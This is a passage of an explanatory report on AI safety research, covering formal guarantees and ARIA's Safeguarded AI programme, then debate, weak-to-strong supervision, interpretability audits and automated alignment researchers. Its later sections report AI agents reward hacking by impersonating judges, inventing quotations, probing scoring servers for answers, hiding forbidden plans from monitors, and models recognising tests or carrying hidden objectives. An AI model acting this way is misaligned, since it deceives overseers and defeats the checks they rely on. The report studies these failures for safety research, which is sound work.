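0.9 × 5 + 0.5 = 5,

so it is still within the range. The same reasoning applies to every later step. A machine that starts within 5 degrees of its target therefore never leaves the range, and never gets near 10. One line of arithmetic has covered every possible sequence of disturbances within the assumed limit, and there are infinitely many of them.

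Suppose the real disturbance stays at 1.2, perhaps because somebody has left a furnace door open. The error then approaches 12, the solution of 0.9x + 1.2 = x. Starting from 5, it passes 10 on the twelfth step and the machine breaks. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about w was false.

A more cautious designer could have allowed for larger disturbances. The range from −10 to 10 also works as a certificate for any w up to 1, since 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. With a constant disturbance of 1.2, no certificate exists because the machine is unsafe.

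A monitor could still have raised the alarm eleven steps before the breach. It could measure x and calculate w by subtracting 0.9 times the old error from the new one. The first step takes x from 5 to 5.7, so w was 1.2, far outside the assumed limit. A backup controller that removed half the error at each step would then bring x towards 2.4. This depends on two further assumptions about the physical world, that the sensor is accurate and that the backup is strong enough.

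If disturbances are random and occasionally very large, no range is perfectly safe, and the certificate has to limit a probability. Engineers then look for a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale, and a standard theorem says that

P(ever reaching danger) ≤ the score at the start.

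For example, if a gambler in a fair game starts with £1 and cannot borrow, her chance of ever holding £1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, whatever her betting strategy.

Real systems have too many variables for anyone to find such a score by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks to find certificates and having a small trusted program check them. She argues that this may work for systems such as a neural network controlling a power grid, where a conventional proof may be infeasible.

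### ARIA changes course

The programme is the largest attempt described here to put the framework into practice. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director, with £59 million in funding. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

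Under the plan, some teams would create the mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. One non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would apply the resulting "gatekeeper AI" to problems such as energy networks and clinical trials, according to the programme's funding page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nine teams were starting on the applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

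In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the skills the £18 million was meant to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no winner. ARIA moved the money to the mathematical tools so that future models could use them.

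ARIA later dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and focused the programme's applications on cybersecurity instead. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, explains that rapid progress had disproved a hypothesis behind the original plan, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper protects society only from the AI that goes through it, so it protects few people beyond its own users if anyone can use an equally capable model through an ordinary chat window. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, accordingly wrote in the May 2026 thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that attackers cannot break into.

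That month ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, invited teams to build important security software and prove its key properties with the help of AI. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team that can see all the work attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

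ARIA changed course before anyone had built the full version of a gatekeeper, so its decision does not show that gatekeepers would fail technically. The decision does make it seem less likely that a successful demonstration will come early enough to shape how companies release AI. No one has yet carried out the demonstration ARIA had planned, which was meant to show that a general-purpose AI can do useful work in the physical world under a proved limit on harm.

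### How far proof has reached

Software suits mathematical guarantees because a program is already a mathematical object. *Formal verification* means proving by machine-checked mathematics that a system, as modelled, meets its specification. Its best-known success is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). In 2009, seL4's developers published a proof that the code does what its specification requires.

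DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, then tried such software in real vehicles through its HACMS programme. Engineers installed seL4 and other verified components in several of them, including a helicopter that can carry a crew, and the components withstood sustained attacks by a red team. This is stronger evidence than a proof alone, because the attackers could look for flaws the proof did not cover. Kathleen Fisher, who led the programme, later became ARIA's chief executive.

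The labor required kept such successes rare. According to ARIA, the proof of seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take nearly 3,000 person-years. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of proof. New hardware also requires new proofs. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the seL4 proofs, announced only in August 2026 that it had completed the main security proofs for AArch64, the processor design in most smartphones. Under a published list of assumptions, these proofs establish that one program cannot read or alter another's data without permission.

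AI can reduce the work of writing proofs without anyone having to trust the AI. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, because the proof checker will reject every invalid proof and the model can try again.

Early scores were already respectable. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge et al.) gave GPT-4-generation models more than 750 programs in Dafny, a language designed for verification, and asked them to add the hints that its automatic prover needs. The best model succeeded on 68%. A harder benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues in 2025 supplied only the specification, so the model had to write both the program and anything needed to prove it correct. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, and ARIA reports success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a general proof checker. Dafny finds much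 of the proof by itself, which probably explains part of the difference. Both benchmarks consist largely of short tasks, so *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) drew 849 proof tasks from eight real systems written in Rust.

By autumn 2026, AI was proving properties of widely used software. De Moura, the creator of Lean, describes how a general-purpose model with no special training in proof translated the compression library zlib into Lean. The model then proved that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original.

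In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The method started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into the claim that no input of up to 64 megabytes can crash the program, then proved that claim for the compiled machine code. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the same fuzz tests had missed, which is unusually direct evidence that proof finds bugs testing misses.

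EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of these guarantees. They cover 239 specific entry points into the libraries and apply to a mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They concern only crashes and memory errors, so a library could satisfy them even if it always returned wrong answers.

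In November, Google DeepMind used a team of AI agents to prove deeper security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal, again at the level of machine code (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One of these is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals the current keys still cannot read earlier messages. The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Those 26,000 lines are still long and difficult to read.

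Others are extending proof to more kinds of hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete program running on x86, the processor design in most desktop computers and servers. x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V. *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (Fonseca) describes a start-up that is translating the rules of Nvidia's graphics chips into Lean. Such work could eventually show that a chip carries out a neural network's arithmetic correctly, but not that the network's answers are safe to act on.

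Results in mathematics also show how good AI has become at finding proofs. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, from the verification company Galois, cites AI-assisted solutions to long-standing problems posed by Paul Erdős. It also describes AI systems that translated proofs worthy of a Fields Medal into Lean and filled in the gaps automatically. But mathematicians usually agree on what a conjecture means before anyone proves it, while for an AI system operating in the world, deciding what to prove may be most of the work.

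### What a proof leaves out

When proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty moves to writing the specification. Even a specification that looks complete can leave something out. The theorem about zlib guarantees that a file survives compression and decompression, but not that compression makes the file smaller. A program that only wrapped each file in the right format could satisfy it. A useless compressor would hurt nobody, but an AI that searches hard for ways to satisfy a more important specification may find an omission there.

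Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem. "Never give harmful advice" is hard even to state formally, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Ammann likewise expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and that people will need better tools for examining them.

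Their main reply is that AI can help with specifications too. It can suggest them, criticise them, and find cases where two versions disagree, so that a person can decide which was intended. Shuvendu Lahiri's *Intent formalization* (2026), which Ammann cites, calls the translation of people's intentions into formal specifications a grand challenge for reliable programming with AI agents. But a proof checker cannot detect a mistake in this translation. If an AI misunderstands what someone wants and writes a plausible specification, every later proof will be valid but will not show that the program does what the person wanted. People have to catch the error by looking at examples, so this step still requires some testing and judgement. That is still an improvement if the specification is much shorter than the program, because reviewers can concentrate on the specification.

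Specifying the behaviour of the whole system also helps. Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every photograph, but it is much easier to specify that a car must keep a certain distance from anything in its path, whatever its camera software outputs. Engineers then have to show that the car keeps this distance even when the camera software makes mistakes, which usually means proving limits on how large or frequent those mistakes can be.

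Even when software is well specified and formally verified, attackers have broken in by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Researchers can extend the proofs down from source code to machine code and then to the chip, but an attacker can always try the layer below the last proof. Many attacks also involve no faulty code at all. ARIA cites estimates that purely technical attacks, which do not rely on tricking staff or tampering with suppliers, account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect code would leave most of that cost in place.

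People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that an accurate model of human behaviour would have to be something like a human-level AI, and nobody could interpret it. They propose instead to specify a range of things a person might do and require safety for all of them. This works well if the range is narrow. A verified car that had to allow for any pedestrian leaping in front of it could hardly drive at all, so its designers would have to exclude some behaviour as too unlikely. They would then be relying on a judgement about people, much as the designer of the temperature controller relied on a judgement about draughts.

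The paper offers two further replies to the general objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. But a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything that could go wrong, and people may find the AI's model impossible to inspect. The second reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least forces people to write them down. This is useful, and a good safety case does it too, but it does not make the assumptions more likely to be true.

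A proof also has to match the system that is running. Ammann notes that a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to that system. This question comes up again with every update. AI should help a great deal here if it can write proofs quickly, because a developer can then require a new one before each change takes effect. Dalrymple and his co-authors also expect costs to fall over time, since developers could reuse good specifications and tools but have to repeat thorough tests for each new model.

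These objections do not undermine the results for software, where the specification is often clear and the environment is a machine that people designed. They are much stronger against a guarantee that a general-purpose assistant will never harm anyone. Many advocates would accept more limited guarantees at first. The 2024 paper suggests DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. Such devices could limit the damage from an AI system even if nobody can guarantee how the system itself will behave.

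### Bengio's probabilistic variant

In Bengio's approach to a guarantee, a neural network would learn the world model, so no one would have to write it by hand. The network would learn many possible theories of the world and estimate how probable each one is, given the data. The system would then use all of these theories to estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. In 2025, Bengio and several co-authors developed the idea into a proposal for a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own in the world. It could answer scientific questions or act as a guardrail for AI systems that do pursue goals.

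Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm, and it has three theories about what a new industrial process will do.

| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of harm if it is true | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The process is stable | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| It leaks occasionally | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| It overheats at full scale | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

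The overall risk is about 2.8%, so the guardrail blocks the process. Almost all of that risk comes from the least likely theory, overheating. If the network had not generated that theory, the other two would have shared all the probability, the estimated risk would have been about 0.3%, and the guardrail would have allowed the process. The method's safety therefore depends on how well it searches for theories that predict harm.

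More computation should reduce this danger, because the estimates approach the correct probabilities as the network trains for longer. But knowing that the estimates will eventually converge is not enough to work out how large the error is today. On the scale that Bengio and his co-authors published in 2024, a method that only converges in the long run reaches level 6, two levels below what they consider necessary for strong guarantees. To reach that higher level, it would also need a formula for the error that remains after a limited amount of computation.

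Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. At that point Scientist AI was a research plan with philanthropic funding, and nobody had produced a version with a proved limit on harm. It is aimed at a much wider range of situations than ARIA's tools, including ones that no engineer has modelled, and the assurance it offers is correspondingly weaker.

### A result that would extend proof beyond software

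The Signal and seL4 proofs concern systems that follow written rules. To show that proof can cover more than such systems, researchers would need to guarantee the behaviour of a physical system controlled by a neural network, under disturbances they did not choose. A section of an electricity network would be a suitable trial. It would have an AI controller, a monitor and a backup, with a certificate for the three working together. Ammann describes this kind of combined system as a goal for later applications.

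The researchers would have to publish the world model, the specification and the limit on failure before the trial began, so that nobody could adjust them afterwards. An independent red team would attack the assumptions as well as the code, for example by feeding the sensors false readings or creating combinations of faults that the model left out. The monitor would need to detect when real conditions departed from the model, early enough for the backup to act. The controller would also have to perform about as well as the ordinary one it replaced, because otherwise it could pass the trial by switching the network off.

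A year without failures could show whether disturbances stayed within the assumed ranges and whether the monitor caught those that did not, though it would not confirm a limit of one in a million. If disturbances in the real network repeatedly fell outside those ranges in ways nobody had foreseen, that would be strong evidence that guarantees of this kind do not yet work for physical systems. If this happened rarely, and the backup worked each time, the case for trying the approach in a hospital or a transport network would be much stronger.

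Some groundwork exists. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents that act in the world and another at Birmingham on supermartingale certificates. A team from the start-up HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. ARIA let its first-round projects on physical systems continue when it cancelled the second round. Ammann leaves open whether progress will justify another call for applications in 2027, the programme's final year.

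## The view that AI can help safety research keep up

Many researchers at the leading AI developers see the rapid progress that led ARIA to change course as an opportunity. If models will soon be able to do most technical work, they can do safety research as well.

These researchers treat alignment as an experimental science. They train a model, watch how it goes wrong, change something and try again. Today's models are the best subjects for this work because they already flatter users, cheat on tasks and state falsehoods in ways that researchers can measure. But there are too few people to do the work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report from Anthropic, that they have far more promising ideas than researchers to pursue them. Time spent on well-defined problems also leaves researchers less time for the vaguer problems that most need human judgement.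 Thousands of AI agents working in parallel could, in principle, do months of the well-defined work in hours.

In its full form, the plan starts with people satisfying themselves that one generation of AI agents is not *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. Those agents help gather evidence about the next, slightly more capable generation, which then helps assess the one after it. People hand over more of the research at each step. The hope is that the gap in capability is always small enough for one generation to help assess the next, but a mistaken approval could undermine all the later ones.

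### What alignment methods have to solve

AISI divides the technical work into three problems. One is *scalable oversight*, the problem of how to reward the right behaviour when people can no longer judge it efficiently. A developer who rewards whatever looks good to a struggling reviewer will train a model to produce behaviour that looks good, whether or not it is.

A low average error rate can hide a dangerous pattern, so guarantees against the worst case are needed. Suppose a coding model makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000. Ordinary checks will catch many of these mistakes if they are scattered at random. But if they all occur when the model is writing the software that monitors it, the danger is much greater, even though the average is the same. AISI wants interpretability research to help rule out such patterns.

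Elicitation means getting a model to do its best work. People will need AI assistance to supervise tasks they cannot judge alone. If an assistant finds only half the flaws it could, they are less protected than they realise.

### Debate before a weaker judge

The best-known method of scalable oversight is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which wins. Since only the winner is rewarded, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

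Suppose one system claims to have done a 1,024-step calculation, and the judge has time to check only one step. The opponent asks for the result at the halfway point. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half of the calculation must contain an error, so the opponent picks that half and asks for the result at its midpoint. After ten rounds, one disputed step is left, and the judge checks it.

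This intuition underlies the main theorem about debate, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises. If both sides play perfectly, a judge capable of only modest computation can still get correct answers to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that took.

Real arguments do not always divide so neatly. A debater may know that a long argument contains an error but be unable to say where. Theorists call such an argument obfuscated. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a new form of debate to reduce this risk. The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last step right.

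Most early experiments tested debate on finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model. The model answered a mathematics problem as the solver, then argued as the critic that the answer was wrong. A weaker model read both and voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

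They also trained a solver without a critic, and it soon learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the developer intended.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the last two. The gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on. This matters more in practice, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when to stop training.

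The critic also learned to cheat. In early trials it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 150 words or less prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They tested only mathematics, where a persuasive falsehood is probably easier to expose than in a question about values.

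*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether debate works. The researchers tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, and debate helped in three. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate, which would reduce the computation needed. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions before relying on a judge.

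People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technical developments. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, some participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one side.

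| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but random guessing would get 50% of these questions right, so 57.6% is a poor basis for approving a powerful AI system. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

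The debaters in that study were not trained to win. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how verdicts change when one side uses rhetorical tricks. They had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Some debaters used jargon, padding, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. On average, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick might have a smaller effect. But a debater that has practised on millions of verdicts might be considerably better at swaying judges.

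### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Debate is meant to make the supervisor stronger. Researchers have also studied how much a model can learn from a supervisor that remains weaker than it is. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI devised an experiment in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for a future AI system. The small model labels a set of examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers train the large model on those labels. They also train a copy of the large model on the correct labels to find out how well it could have done.

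The usual score is *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (trained model − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the large model reaches 75% after training on the supervisor's labels, then

PGR = (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 15/20 = 0.75.

A score of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as if every label had been correct.

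A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a good deal in earlier training. The teacher's labels mainly have to show it which task to do, and it may not learn the random mistakes in them. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous because the student can learn them as part of the task. For example, if human supervisors always prefer confident answers, a capable model will learn that preference.

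A high PGR does not guarantee high accuracy or a large improvement. The model in the example still gets a quarter of its answers wrong, and a rise from 60% to 60.75% would also score 0.75 if the ceiling were 61%. Calculating the ceiling also requires correct answers, which people will lack when they supervise systems that know more than they do. The experiment can identify promising training methods, but developers would have to trust that those methods still work where they cannot measure the result.

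### What interpretability can show about a model's goals

Looking inside a model might reveal a hidden goal that its behaviour does not. Proving that a model has no such goal would be better still. However, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result showing that it is NP-hard to decide whether a neural network has a given alignment property for every possible input, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general. Particular networks and properties may be much easier to check. For now, interpretability researchers mostly look for evidence of goals instead of trying to prove their absence.

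Researchers use an *auditing game* to test how well their tools work. For Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. In earlier games, some interpretability tools helped auditors by leading them to the training data that had created the objective. This approach is less useful in practice because such data may be very rare or may not exist.

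In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a tool that does not need the data. One copy of a model turns *activations*, the numbers a model computes while processing text, into an ordinary sentence. Another copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from that sentence alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, which favours sentences that capture the information in the numbers.

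Auditors with this tool found the hidden motivation of a specially trained model 12–15% of the time. Without it, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. That is at least a fourfold improvement, but they still failed in about six out of seven attempts, even though the model certainly had a hidden motivation to find.

The tool also helps researchers judge whether safety tests are believable. On a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the tool's sentences suggested that the model recognised the test 16% of the time, although it never wrote that it had. The figure was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and below 1% for ordinary conversations. These figures depend on the sentences being accurate, and some sentences are plainly false, such as those that mention details absent from the text. Anthropic therefore looks for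 recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other means. The tool takes too much computation to run on everything a model does.

A planted goal may also be easier or harder to find than one that emerges during normal training, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that nobody knows how well success at finding planted goals carries over to emergent ones. *Pando* (2026) adds that auditors can often get the hidden information just by questioning the model, which makes it hard to isolate what an auditing tool contributed. However, in *Did you lie?* (2026), a version of Meta's Llama model with a known hidden objective answered questions about that objective unreliably, so a lie detector that depends on a model's reports about itself may also fail.

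In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues doubt that current methods are enough for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Interpretability can now give investigators good leads and sometimes expose a hidden goal, but failing to find a problem this way is weak evidence that none exists.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

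The strongest evidence that AI can supply the missing labour comes from two Anthropic experiments. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways to train a strong model under a weak supervisor. Each agent proposed ideas and ran experiments in its own closed environment, and shared findings and code with the others on a forum. The agents could submit results to a scoring server as often as they liked.

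The models they studied were small, with a student about eight times the size of its supervisor, and the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

Their best idea also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the team tried a third idea on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the improvement was half a point, which could easily have been chance. The team suspects that it applied the method badly, and it had tried only one simple way of getting the model's opinions.

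The agents also cheated in ways the authors had not predicted. For instance, an agent could change one answer, resubmit and see whether its score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the programming task, agents ran the code they were supposed to be judging, so they did not need the supervisor. The authors tried to block such tricks, but the agents found new ones. The authors concluded that researchers should test the agents' ideas on data the agents have never had access to.

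In August Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, put this lesson into practice. They chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, and assigned five agents to each for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write a short paper describing its method, and then train a small model for about half an hour. It had to finish the paper before seeing any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks by the share of the gap it had closed:

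gap closed = (score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score).

The researchers hid one benchmark per failure from the agents and ran open-ended audits in which another AI made up new situations. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The agents' methods reduced all ten failures on the hidden benchmarks and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports 85% for the agents and 20% for the people, but the human figure is an average over six researchers. The agents' advantage over the best human proposal was only 20%. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen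 and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

The check for side effects was also fairly loose, since it could miss a drop of 11 points or more in a model's other abilities. Scores for following instructions fell under all ten winning methods, and under five of them they fell by 9.5 to 12 points.

A further trial came closer to the optimists' idea of each model helping to align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. However, the agent had spent that time improving its results on the same audit that produced the final score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive further training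 on other tasks.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts across the ten failures. In most of these, the agent had trained the same model again hoping for a lucky score, but in some it tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. Anthropic thinks it caught most cases because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

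A later version of the study has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

### When nobody can check the answer

That limit is the main objection to this view. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (AISI's Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can readily agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they cannot. Writing code for an experiment or a proof that a machine can check is a crisp task. Deciding what the experiment implies about a more powerful model is fuzzy, and people often get such judgements wrong without realising it.

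Alignment research relies more on judgement than capability research does, because nobody can safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would. Researchers have to measure substitutes, such as honesty in tests, and judge how much those reveal. Science usually corrects bad judgements in the end. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an ether until experiments showed they were wrong, and the mistake hurt nobody. A mistaken judgement about a powerful AI system might be corrected only after the system is released.

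Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no agent tried to sabotage it. They expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to spot than people's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no human colleague would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And agents can produce far more papers than anyone has time to read carefully.

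Even correct papers can mislead when someone adds them up. Suppose researchers think at first that a new model is as likely as not to be scheming. They then read ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming rise to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which puts the chance of scheming at about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong, and the papers show nothing if it is, the chance of scheming is

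0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%, which is fifty times higher. Agents built from the same model are especially likely to share assumptions like this. Debate does not solve the problem, because existing versions break a claim into steps that either hold or fail, and have no good way to combine uncertain evidence that overlaps.

AISI is also concerned about what it calls "automation collapse". *Automation collapse*, a 2024 essay associated with its safety-case team, compares different ways of using AI in safety research. In the most cautious, people design the alignment method and AI fills in details. In a more ambitious version, AI invents the method and people check it only by how the resulting models perform in experiments. People then still need to argue that those experiments would expose an unsafe model. That argument is as hard to make as the one for a method they designed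 themselves, so the ambitious version collapses into the cautious one. Even if AI greatly speeds up the search for a method, people still have to show that the method is safe.

People could avoid the collapse by judging the AI's explanation of why its method is safe. But the explanation is itself fuzzy work that people would have to check, and it may be long, unfamiliar and written by a system that has learned what reviewers find convincing.

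### How the optimists answer

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives the most developed reply. He would first automate research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and do an enormous amount of it. Its results, such as better interpretability tools and a better understanding of how training shapes behaviour, would then help people evaluate the rest. Carlsmith is also somewhat reassured that other fields, including capability research, face the same difficulty, because companies that want AI to do valuable work of every kind will have strong commercial reasons to learn how to check it.

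Wen and colleagues make a similar argument about their own experiment on learning from a weak supervisor. Success on this problem can be checked, and a general solution would let people train agents on tasks that nobody can grade. They expect that the main job of human researchers will be to design good tests for agents to work on.

Both replies depend on results carrying over from problems with an answer key to problems without one. There is little evidence so far that they do. The agents' ideas carried over unevenly even between tasks the researchers could grade, and the attempt on a production model produced no clear gain. Commercial demand is not a complete answer either, because customers have a harder time noticing errors in a safety assessment than faulty code. Still, Carlsmith's plan does not need AI to solve the hardest problems right away. Agents that did only the checkable part,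 at $22 an hour, would already be valuable because they would free human researchers for the rest.

Help from AI might not be enough for safety research to keep up with capability, though. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each idea took half an hour to train. Some failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

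### An experiment that could decide the question

The disagreement is about whether people can get trustworthy answers from AI agents when they cannot check those answers themselves. Researchers can test this on questions that someone else can check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's training cutoff, or tasks that specialists can judge but the supervisors cannot.

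A decisive version would have agents investigate dozens of such questions and state how confident they were in each conclusion. Supervisors without access to the answers would decide what to believe, using debate, interpretability and any other help they liked. A red team would instruct some of the agents to hide errors in their papers. The researchers would count how many of those errors the supervisors caught and check whether conclusions held with 95% confidence were right about 95% of the time. A team of people working without agents would provide the baseline.

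To test this objection, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with increasingly capable agents while keeping the supervisors' skill the same. If the supervisors' confidence kept matching their accuracy as the gap in ability widened, using AI to help with safety research would look much safer. If they stayed confident while their accuracy fell, the objection would be right, and more automated research would make the problem worse.

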